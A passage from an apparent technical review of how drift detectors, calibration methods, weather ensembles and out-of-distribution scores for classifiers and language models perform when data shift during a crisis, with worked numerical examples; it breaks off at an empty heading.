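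Fricker and colleagues tested the methods on simulated outbreaks lasting 3 to 15 days, with thresholds set so that each method gave a false signal every 100 days on average. For comparison, they also tested a CUSUM that tracked errors in a forecast based on the previous 56 days. In one scenario with medium-sized outbreaks, C1 and C2 caught about 25% to 35%, while the CUSUM caught nearly 80% of the longest ones. With large outbreaks, C1 missed more as the outbreaks grew longer. If it failed to detect an outbreak early, the extra patients entered its baseline and made later detection harder. The two-day gap in C2 prevented much of this.

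A 56-day baseline can also absorb a change if the change is slow enough. The forecast in that study extends a trend line fitted to the past 56 days. A steady rise lasting all 56 days would therefore match the forecast exactly and leave no error for the CUSUM to accumulate. The outbreaks in the simulation were far too short to test this.

*Assessing the Early Aberration Reporting System's Ability* (Hagen, Fricker and colleagues, 2011) tested the system on local clinics' records of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. The standard version performed poorly compared with a CUSUM-based method and with one of two versions that a local health department had adapted. Hagen and colleagues concluded that using more historical data would improve routine monitoring. They also concluded that better defining which complaints count as flu could help substantially, so the seven-day baseline was probably not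 the only weakness.

### ADWIN and baselines that choose their own length

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids fixing the length of the baseline in advance. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced it in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* so that users wouldn't have to guess how quickly conditions would change. It keeps a window of recent values and examines ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε, it drops the oldest values until no such difference remains. For values between 0 and 1, the basic threshold is

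ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

where n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ limits the chance of dropping data when nothing has changed. The more data each part contains, the smaller the difference that ADWIN can detect.

ADWIN detects slow changes better than a seven-day window does because its window keeps growing while conditions look stable. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time over 10,000 predictions, and its error rate then rises by one percentage point every 100 predictions. With δ at 0.002, ADWIN would start to drop old data after roughly 1,500 more predictions. The error rate would by then be about 25%, so ADWIN does react, but only after the model has made many extra errors.

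ADWIN can absorb more change if nobody treats the dropped data as a warning. Many systems use it to decide when a model should forget old data and adapt, without human involvement. After each adjustment, the remaining data become the new baseline. A crisis could therefore move a system far from its original baseline through a series of adjustments, even though the software works as intended each time.

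The changes ADWIN can detect also depend on the data the operator gives it. According to *skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN*, in the documentation for scikit-multiflow, a software library for learning from data streams, the library's own learners give ADWIN a 1 for each correct prediction and a 0 for each wrong one. This lets ADWIN detect concept shift, but only as fast as the correct answers arrive. An operator can give it inputs or confidences instead, which removes the wait but brings back the limits of monitoring inputs alone.

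### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a range or set of answers that should contain the truth a chosen share of the time, say 90%. To build a range, the method finds the size that 90% of the model's errors on past labelled examples stayed within, and allows that much on either side of the new forecast. This works if new data resemble the old, but when they no longer do, the ranges can miss the truth far more than 10% of the time.

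Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed a correction in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The method adjusts the miss rate it aims for, α_t, whenever it learns an outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + s(α − err_t)

Here α is the intended miss rate, s is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the last range missed and 0 if it didn't. With α at 10% and s at 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next range. A hit raises α_t by 0.1 points, which narrows the next range slightly, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

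Over a long enough period, this brings the miss rate close to 10% whatever happens to the data. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker because it applies only on average over the stream. With these settings, the miss rate over T outcomes is within 91/T of the target. That is less than one percentage point over 10,000 outcomes, but over 1,000 it allows a miss rate of up to 19%. During a short crisis, the miss rate could therefore be well above 10% without breaking the guarantee.

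During a long crisis, the miss rate could look normal while the forecasts became useless. If α_t starts at 10%, twelve misses in a row push it below zero, and the method then gives a range that includes every possible answer and so cannot miss. If conditions were so strange that every narrower range failed, the method could settle into a cycle of nine unlimited ranges and one miss, which meets the promised 90% coverage. An alarm on the miss rate would soon stop, even though a hospital would learn nothing from a forecast of between zero and infinitely many admissions. The width of the ranges would reveal the problem at once, so an operator should monitor that too. The method also needs outcomes to be recorded promptly, because it cannot widen the ranges in response to misses until they are recorded.

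### Why designers use moving baselines

EARS started as a system that health departments could set up quickly for events such as the Olympic Games, where there was little or no past data. Interest in such methods grew after the anthrax letters of 2001. Hutwagner and colleagues explain that most older methods needed at least five years of data, while C1 and C2 can start after little more than a week. A short baseline also comes from the same season as the day being tested, and a seven-day one includes every day of the week.

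A fixed baseline causes many false alarms when patient numbers vary by season or grow. One of the simulated series in Fricker and colleagues averages 90 patients a day, with a seasonal swing of 80 in either direction and a daily standard deviation of 10. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the yearly average would go off on about 138 days a year from the season alone. A clinic with 100 patients a day and the same standard deviation would pass the threshold permanently within about 18 months if it grew by 20% a year, and staff would soon stop investigating either alarm.

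The moving baseline removes these false alarms the same way it hides a slow crisis. At its steepest, the seasonal rise in that simulated series is about 0.14 standard deviations a day, not far from the 0.2 in the table. A seven-day window contains almost nothing to distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires either knowledge of what usually happens at that time of year or information from outside the series.

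A longer baseline doesn't always give better results. Hutwagner and colleagues simulated 56,000 six-year series and found that C1 detected 60% of outbreaks and C2 detected 71%. The historical limits method, which compares recent counts with the same period in the previous five years, detected only 44%, with a similar rate of false alarms. But these percentages pool single-day spikes with slower outbreaks. They are evidence that short baselines work for outbreaks in general, but methods that use them could still miss a gradual build-up.

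The obvious remedy is to run a fixed and a moving baseline together. The moving one can detect a sudden jump against the current season, while the fixed one limits how far the system can drift before someone has to look. EARS offered both short-baseline and five-year methods. By the earlier formula, adding a second monitor without increasing the total number of false alarms delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only about 1.4 observations. The greater burden is the staff time needed to update the fixed baseline regularly for growth and for permanent changes in how people use the service.

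Those updates should wait until a person has found out why the data changed. A fixed baseline that software resets every month becomes another moving baseline with a longer window. The adaptive methods also need a fixed comparison. Operators can record how often ADWIN has dropped data and how wide the conformal ranges have become, and compare both with their values from when the system was last known to work well.

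## Experiments on confidence and calibration under shifted data

A model's own confidence is the easiest warning for an operator to get, because it comes with every answer, before outcomes are known. But an operator can take it at face value only if it falls at least as fast as accuracy when conditions change. If a shift cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 60% but its mean confidence drops only to 80%, its confidence overstates its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

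| Per 1,000 answers | Ordinary data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Errors that the confidence implies | 100 | 200 |
| Actual errors | 100 | 400 |

An operator who planned to switch the model off if its accuracy fell below 75% would leave it running. Deferring uncertain cases to a human would help only partly. Suppose every answer has a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the system defers when confidence is below 70%. It defers 167 cases in 1,000 on ordinary data and 500 after the shift. If it answers the other 500 itself and gets 400 right, it makes 100 errors, although 95% confidence implies only 25.

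A drift detector that monitors confidence needs only a clear fall in confidence to raise an alarm. With one false alarm per 1,000 answers, the CUSUM formula gives a delay of about 24 answers in this example. That is fast, but the alarm would look the same if accuracy had fallen only to 80%.

### The 2019 benchmark

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how classifiers' confidence changes when the data shifts. The researchers trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on increasingly distorted data. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each to images from CIFAR-10 and the 1,000-class ImageNet. They also rotated handwritten digits, gave a text classifier newsgroup posts on topics it had never learned, and replaced a growing share of the categories in online advertising records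 with random ones.

The simplest method tested uses the network's highest class probability as its confidence. Temperature scaling rescales the network's scores after training. Dropout repeats the prediction many times with random parts of the network switched off and averages the results. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. Stochastic variational inference learns a range of plausible values for the network's weights.

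Accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortion grew, for every method tested. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) over all the shifted versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: 75th percentile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: 75th percentile | Ad clicks: median | Ad clicks: 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
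| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Good calibration on the ordinary test set did not usually carry over to shifted data. Stochastic variational inference did best on the distorted digits but was hard to get working on larger problems. Versions of it and of dropout that need less computation, and vary only the network's last layer, did worse on the shifted pictures than an uncorrected network.

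Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria, then tested them on data that also included sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, answers given with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time. A rule that let the system act alone at that confidence would have let all of those errors through.

### Why temperature scaling fails on shifted data

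A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first. With two classes whose scores differ by g, the confidence is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

The operator chooses T to fit labelled examples held back from training. Suppose that on ordinary data the gap g is 4.4 and the model is right 90% of the time. The uncorrected confidence is 98.8%, and setting T to 2 lowers it to 90%, which matches the accuracy. On shifted data the gap shrinks to 2.8 and accuracy drops to 60%, but with T still at 2, the confidence is 80%. T would have to be about 6.9 to lower the confidence to 60%, and nobody could calculate that without labels from the new conditions.

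Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, point out that temperature scaling relies on the assumption that a correction fitted to the old data will suit the new data. In their tests on an ImageNet classifier, it reduced ECE from 0.088 to 0.048 on newly collected photographs that resembled the originals. On black-and-white sketches of the same objects, it reduced ECE from 0.223 to 0.161, which is still a large error.

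One proposed method fits several temperatures in advance, each to pictures corrupted at a different intensity. For new pictures, it uses the temperature from the corrupted set whose mean confidence is closest to theirs. This reduced the ECE on sketches to 0.107. But the method relies on mean confidence falling as the shift grows, so a shift that left the model confident would make it choose a temperature fitted to nearly normal data. A simpler version, which fits one temperature to all the corrupted sets together, improved calibration under strong corruption but worsened it under mild corruption.

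### Why ensembles do better

Like the D3M monitor, an ensemble relies on disagreement between models. When the models disagree, averaging their predictions lowers the ensemble's confidence. Suppose ten networks classify an X-ray, each with 95% confidence in its own answer. If all ten predict pneumonia, the average probability of pneumonia is 95%. If seven predict pneumonia and three do not, the average is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68%, even though each network's confidence is still 95%.

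The advantage of ensembles does not seem to come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks and found no improvement in calibration under medium or strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble and needed about five times as much computation as a single network.

But averaging lowers confidence only where the networks disagree, and separately trained networks can make the same mistake. This may be part of why the ensemble had an ECE of at least 0.110 on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets. On the advertising data, the ensemble's median ECE was slightly worse than that of a single uncorrected network, although at most levels of shift it was better at ranking users by their likelihood of clicking.

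### Realistic shifts and foundation models

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of comparison with shifts that occur in practice. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical. For example, they trained a model to assess breast density on images from one mammography scanner, then tested it on images from other scanners. Other tests used chest X-rays from a different source, retinal photographs from other countries and tissue slides stained differently. They combined five training methods with ten ways of correcting confidence after training.

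Classifiers built on foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data, were much better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. This held for every correction the researchers applied, and a further test indicated that the earlier training, not the models' size, was responsible. Correcting the confidences afterwards still helped. The 2019 figures are therefore a poor guide to how badly a current image classifier would do, though calibration under shift remains a problem.

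For single models, the most effective correction was temperature scaling with photographs of textures added to the calibration data. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one texture for every ten ordinary examples and labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to any class. High confidence on a texture then counts as an error, which raises the temperature. This improved calibration under shift on every dataset, even though the textures were unrelated to mammograms or tissue slides. It did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data.

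The researchers also tested changes to training. For models trained from scratch, the lowest uncorrected ECE on seven of the eight datasets came from combining label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct answer below 100%, with a penalty for overconfident predictions. On two of those datasets, the combination halved the ECE. After a post-training correction, no special training method was consistently better than the standard one.

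Better calibration on shifted data often meant worse calibration on ordinary data. With models trained from scratch, this trade-off appeared on five of the eight datasets. It arises in the two-class example because raising T to 6.9, which correctly lowers confidence to 60% on shifted data, also lowers it to 65% on ordinary data, where the model is still right 90% of the time. A system that defers below 70% would then send every ordinary case to a human. A hospital would have this extra work every day in exchange for protection it might need once in a decade, and would be tempted to lower the threshold.

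Ensembles reduced the error under shift with every correction tested, even when they had only three members. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging worked better on shifted data, while applying it after averaging worked better on normal data. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence. Ensembles of classifiers built on foundation models gave the best overall results. These classifiers could share mistakes inherited from their earlier training, which is a particular concern if many organisations build on the same few models.

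### Weather ensembles on record-breaking days

Weather forecasting provides a natural test of uncertainty estimates on extreme events. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points. The runs are called members of an ensemble, and a wide spread among them signals low confidence. The ratio of the spread to the typical error should be close to 1, and a lower ratio means that the ensemble is too confident.

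In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that a leading conventional model beat AI models at forecasting record-breaking weather. The AI models gave a single forecast each, so there was no spread of forecasts to examine. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that the comparison was unfair because single-forecast models learn to predict the average of all plausible outcomes, which smooths out extremes.

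Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with the main European physics-based ensemble on forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022. The physics-based ensemble was too confident, with a ratio of spread to error of 0.65 to 0.7 for forecasts about a day ahead, rising to about 0.88 at five days. The AI ensembles were generally well calibrated, and their errors were larger when their spread was wider, which an alarm based on spread would need. One of them, WeatherGen, was slightly too confident when its spread was wide.

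Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. When measured at weather stations, the shares rose to 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble and 50–52% for the AI ensembles. Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble would miss some records, because selecting days that turned out extreme also selects days when the forecast was too low. Still, anyone using the hottest member of an AI ensemble as a worst case would have underestimated about half of the station records.

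These figures do not show whether the spread widened on record-breaking days. An ensemble can include a record because its average was right or because its spread is wide every day. The forecasts for London on 19 July 2022 show that spread can narrow around the wrong temperature. Four and a half days ahead, the AI and physics-based ensembles were similar. As the day approached, the physics-based members clustered below the temperature that London reached, and by 36 hours ahead all of them were too low. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the true value.

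Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also examined more extreme heat, over two local standard deviations above the old record. Two days ahead, two AI ensembles predicted such heat about two-thirds as often as it occurred, and two others predicted it more than twice as often as it occurred. The physics-based ensemble predicted it eight times as often as it occurred. There were only 28 such cases, many probably from the same heatwaves, so the exact ratios mean little. But the AI ensembles erred in both directions, so an operator could not apply the same correction to all of them.

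The spread also depends on how engineers build the ensemble. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compared two AI ensembles for regional weather. One used diffusion, which turns random noise into a forecast step by step, and was too confident for many variables. The other was trained on a score that rewards realistic spread. It was much closer to calibrated but produced less sharp storms. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) found that the choice of model and the way engineers varied its starting conditions strongly affected the spread. A spread threshold that works for one ensemble may therefore not work for another.

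These tests of unfamiliar conditions are also fairly mild. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a local weather record may resemble weather that a globally trained model has seen elsewhere. Record heat in London, for instance, might look like an ordinary summer day in Madrid. A new disease or a failing payments network may resemble nothing in a model's training data.

### What corrupted pictures can show about a crisis

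Synthetic corruption lets researchers increase a shift in steps while keeping reliable labels, because blurring a picture of a dog doesn't change its correct label. They can measure confidence and accuracy at each step and compare methods on the same inputs. The results are good evidence against assuming that the confidence of a model calibrated on ordinary data will fall in line with its accuracy, but weaker evidence that a method that does well on corrupted data will work on other kinds of shift. For example, the adaptive method from Salvador and colleagues did very well on corrupted pictures, but across 12 shifts between artistic, clip-art, product and real-world pictures its average ECE was 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.140 with no correction.

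Benchmarks grade shifts in data by intensity, but pandemics and market collapses have no equivalent scale, so benchmark results can't show how overconfident a model would become in one. The 2019 advertising test is closer to a change in everyday records, but it replaced values at random, whereas people in a crisis change their behaviour in similar ways and for the same reasons. A model might handle random errors in purchase records and still misread a week in which every household bought the same few things.

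Corrupting the inputs also does not change the correct answers, so these benchmarks test only covariate shift, not a concept shift like the new virus in the clinic example.

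## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs

In most experiments on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, researchers train a classifier on some classes, such as dogs and cats, show it pictures from others, such as foxes, and check how well a score separates pictures of the new classes from pictures of the learned ones.

### How the main scores work

A classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and then combines the features into one number per class, the logits. The simplest OOD score is the model's own confidence, the largest of the probabilities it computes from the logits:

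MSP(x) = max_c p(c | x)

MSP stands for maximum softmax probability, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. The energy score uses the logits directly, and a high value suggests an unfamiliar input:

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(logit_c)

MSP and the energy score can disagree because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their size. Suppose one picture has logits of 10, 5 and 0, and another has 5, 0 and −5. Both get an MSP of 99.3%, but their energies are −10 and −5, so the energy score ranks the second as less familiar.

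Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and measures how far the features e(x) lie from the nearest class average μ_c:

M(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ measures how much features normally vary within a class, so a departure from the average raises the score more when the feature usually varies little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, an input that is four units from the average on the first feature alone scores 16. The same departure on the second feature alone scores 0.64.

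All three scores work without any examples of unfamiliar inputs, which is convenient for a crisis that nobody has seen before.

### The benchmark record

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 detection methods on the same data. It tested each classifier on "far" pictures, which look very unlike the training data, and on "near" ones, which differ more subtly. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, the far sets include house numbers and textures, and the near sets show other objects, such as bottles and apples. The table gives AUROCs for the three scores above and two others: the nearest-neighbour score, which measures the distance to similar training examples, and ASH, which prunes and rescales the features before scoring them.

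| Score | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

ASH was the best of these five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, so an operator can't assume that the best detector on one benchmark will be the best on other data. The gap between near and far sets on ImageNet exists partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted those sets by how well detectors did on them. The original *OpenOOD* (2022) had a cleaner rule, in which near sets contain new classes and far sets also look obviously different. By that rule, a new lung disease on an ordinary X-ray would be near, and an X-ray from a broken scanner would probably be far.

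*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports a similar gap for ReAct, a method that clips unusually large features, with AUROCs of about 0.73 and 0.82 on ImageNet's two near sets and 0.91 to 0.95 on the far ones. More accurate classifiers don't reliably improve detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, each trained differently on ImageNet. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard version's 76%, then declined slightly among the more accurate versions. An operator who upgrades a classifier should therefore test its detector again.

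A crisis may also change how familiar things look. To test this, Zhang and colleagues added distorted, restyled and newly collected pictures of familiar classes to the set that detectors were supposed to accept. On ImageNet's near sets, the AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 percentage points, and that of MSP fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

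Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores of this kind cannot solve the problem. MSP and energy measure whether the model is unsure which familiar label to give, and Mahalanobis distance measures whether the features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

In the clearest example, a classifier trained on planes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because a network can tell cats from planes and trucks without learning anything that separates cats from dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. A second classifier, trained on cars and trucks, confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

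Detectors can also mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. A familiar photograph of several objects may have more than one reasonable label, so the model is right to be unsure about it. Scores based on logits separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 ImageNet models and three unfamiliar datasets, an MSP threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

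Li and colleagues used an "oracle" to find out whether detection errors came from the features or the scores. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of pictures labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. Real detectors don't have these labels for unfamiliar pictures, yet even the oracle made mistakes on difficult datasets. Li and colleagues treat these mistakes as errors that no method using those features could avoid. That is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can miss a distinction that a curved boundary would capture.

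A further test, which does not depend on that assumption, limited Mahalanobis distance to the most useful combinations of features for a particular unfamiliar dataset. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in the example shown, the best combinations for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. The features often contain the necessary information, but nobody can know which combinations to use until the unfamiliar data arrive.

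Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with a different detector, which switches off parts of a network and measures how its features respond. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained with labels identified unfamiliar inputs from those responses with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector without labels closed the gap.

### Why scale, ensembles and outlier exposure are not cures

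Larger models learn more features, but Li and colleagues found that the problem shrinks slowly with scale. With the largest model they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle was still more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult near set, and the best real detector did worse than the oracle. Some other models improved sharply on that set, but their earlier training had included the collection from which the "unfamiliar" pictures came. Broad training can't make an event familiar in this way before it has happened.

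The members of an ensemble tend to disagree less as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. Li and colleagues showed this with a classifier for planes, dogs and trucks that allowed for a range of plausible weights in its last layer. More training data made it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until its performance was close to a single model's. Since only the last layer varied, the result is weaker evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks, whose features can differ.

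Outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread its confidence evenly over all classes when it is shown outlier images. It gave the best near-OOD result for CIFAR-100 in OpenOOD v1.5, an average AUROC of 0.88. *AOE* (2026) reports separate results that differ widely, with 0.999 on Tiny ImageNet, which resembles the outliers used in training, and 0.767 on CIFAR-10. Plain MSP, without outlier exposure, scores slightly higher on CIFAR-10, at 0.785, according to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026).

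Li and colleagues found that it also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Giving the classifier an extra "anything else" class has the same difficulty with examples. They trained such a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

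### Where detectors do well

The evidence for out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors is strongest on inputs that are very different from the training data. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, measure how far an input's features would have to move for the classifier to change its answer. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, the best version of their method had an average AUROC of 0.97 on four unfamiliar datasets. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, it also accepted 14% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 57% for maximum softmax probability (MSP).

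Detectors built on generative models are improving too. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model's training loss failed badly at distinguishing textures from ImageNet pictures. *DUO* (2026) gets an AUROC of 0.81 on that kind of task by combining two signals from a diffusion model. It averages 0.88 on textures and house numbers, up from 0.73 for the best earlier method. These test sets all differ greatly from the training data, so the results are better evidence that a detector would notice a broken camera than that it would notice a new disease.

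Operators may also be able to choose detectors better suited to their classifiers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used how a classifier's training features cluster to shortlist suitable detectors, without any unfamiliar data. Using the best detector on each shortlist, rather than always using the strongest single detector, reduced the average shortfall from the best available detector by 55% to 80%, but an operator would still have to work out which detector on the shortlist to use.

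Some poor results come from faults in the benchmark. Balachandran traced an AUROC of 0.326 to a class of documents that researchers had labelled unfamiliar even though the model had trained on it. When he removed the class from the training data, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

But other faults make detectors look better than they are. Developers sometimes fit a detector on a sample of unfamiliar data and test it on more pictures from the same dataset. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) found that such detectors mostly learn to recognise that dataset. On CIFAR-100, one had an AUROC of 0.945 when tested this way and 0.747 on datasets it had never seen. A score that needed no fitting got 0.808. On ImageNet, some of the gain carried over to new datasets, where the fitted detector scored 0.917, against 0.891 without fitting. Choosing a single setting on a separate validation dataset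 did no harm. The lower figures, from new datasets, are the relevant ones for a crisis, because nobody can fit a detector to a crisis beforehand.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A detector that flagged every unfamiliar input would still miss errors on familiar ones, and it would flag some inputs that the model handles correctly. For example, a classifier may mistake an ordinary picture of a husky for a wolf but correctly label a strange picture of a dog. In 2023, Jaeger and colleagues proposed evaluating out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as part of failure detection more broadly, and Guérin and colleagues argued that a safety monitor should be judged on whether it catches the model's errors.

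Whether a flag is correct can depend on which of the two aims is used. Zhang and colleagues consider it a fault when a detector flags a blurred dog, since a person would still recognise it. But their ImageNet classifier's accuracy on familiar classes fell from 76% to 54% when they added the changed pictures of those classes, which means many of those flags would have stopped a wrong answer.

Later work has mostly confirmed that catching errors on familiar inputs and detecting unfamiliar ones favour different scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores were best at the first task, while other kinds were often best at the second. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed for OOD detection were generally worse at catching errors. In robotics, *PREFAIL* (2026) notes that OOD-based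 monitors tend to declare an attempt a failure too early. Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *TrustLoRA*, aim for a system that accepts inputs it classifies correctly, even if their appearance has changed, and rejects both those it misclassifies and those from new classes. They train small add-on modules for the different kinds of failure and combine them so that an operator can adjust the balance.

### Single inputs and pooled flags

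Suppose a system handles a million inputs a day, and 1% of them come from a crisis. Its detector flags 95% of the crisis inputs but also 20% of the ordinary ones.

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 198,000 |
| Crisis | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 207,500 |

Only 4.6% of the flags are correct. If people reviewed every flagged case for one minute each, it would take about 430 people working eight hours. Even a normal day would require about 415, so the employer would probably raise the threshold or switch the detector off.

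The total number of flags is much more informative. Krumpl and colleagues describe incoming data as a mixture with an unknown share π of unfamiliar inputs. If the detector flags a share F of ordinary inputs and C of crisis inputs, then

flag rate = (1 − π)F + πC

Here the rate rises from 20% to 20.75%. If inputs are independent, the standard error over a million of them is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000,000), or 0.04 percentage points. The rise is about 19 standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. About 26,000 inputs, or 37 minutes of data, would be enough for the rise to reach three standard errors. Pooled monitoring can therefore detect a crisis that is barely detectable when a system decides whether to abstain on each input separately.

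The detector in this example is better than many real ones. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* reports CIFAR-100 results in which MSP flagged 55% of ordinary pictures when set to catch 95% of near inputs, and Mahalanobis distance flagged 84%. At those rates, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct, but the flag rate would still rise by about eight standard errors for MSP and three for Mahalanobis distance.

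Pooling works only if the score responds at least a little to the crisis. If the crisis inputs were like the dogs, with an AUROC of 0.537, a threshold that flags 20% of ordinary inputs would flag about 24% of the crisis inputs, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves with equal spread. A day's flag rate would be only about one standard error higher than usual.

Real inputs are not independent either. If weekends and weather normally move the flag rate by half a percentage point from day to day, a rise of 0.75 points is unremarkable, and a larger volume of data won't change that. Small organisations also have less data to pool. For a clinic with 1,000 patients a week, the same rise would be about 0.6 standard errors.

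Some dangers also require a response before a detector can collect many inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring both single inputs and combined data, over several timescales. For example, a warehouse robot has to react at once when the lights fail, while a farm robot has to keep up with plants that change slowly as they grow.

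A pooled alarm also doesn't identify which inputs came from the crisis, but it can show staff when to look. They wouldn't have to check all 207,500 flagged inputs. A random sample of 200 would contain about nine from the crisis, which might be enough for a person to recognise what had changed.

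## Experiments on language models' signals of novelty

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for each possible next token. An operator can use those probabilities to score how unfamiliar a text is. But unfamiliar wording may not correspond to unfamiliar events, since news of a crisis may reach a model in ordinary sentences and a routine message may arrive in an odd format or a rare language.

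### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For tokens u_1 to u_N, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(u_i | u_1, …, u_{i−1}) )

If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity. The table compares three invented texts of 20 tokens each.

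| Text | Token probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Routine news report | 20 at 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Plain report of an unprecedented event | 19 at 0.5, one at 0.001 | 2.7 |
| Harmless list of part numbers | 20 at 0.1 | 10.0 |

An alarm set at a perplexity of 5 would flag the part numbers and miss the unprecedented event. Grammar and stock phrases make most words in a news report easy to predict, so the few that aren't have little effect on the average. In a report of 200 tokens, one equally surprising token would raise the perplexity only from 2.00 to 2.06.

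*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that the perplexities the open model OLMo gave to statements were highly correlated with how often the statements' word sequences appeared in a large training corpus. This supports the reading that perplexity mostly measures how common the wording is. A very low probability at the surprising word also reveals little about the event. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models' predictions do not reliably separate improbable events from impossible ones, so they may not distinguish an unprecedented crisis, which is improbable but possible, from an impossible event.

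### New styles and new subjects

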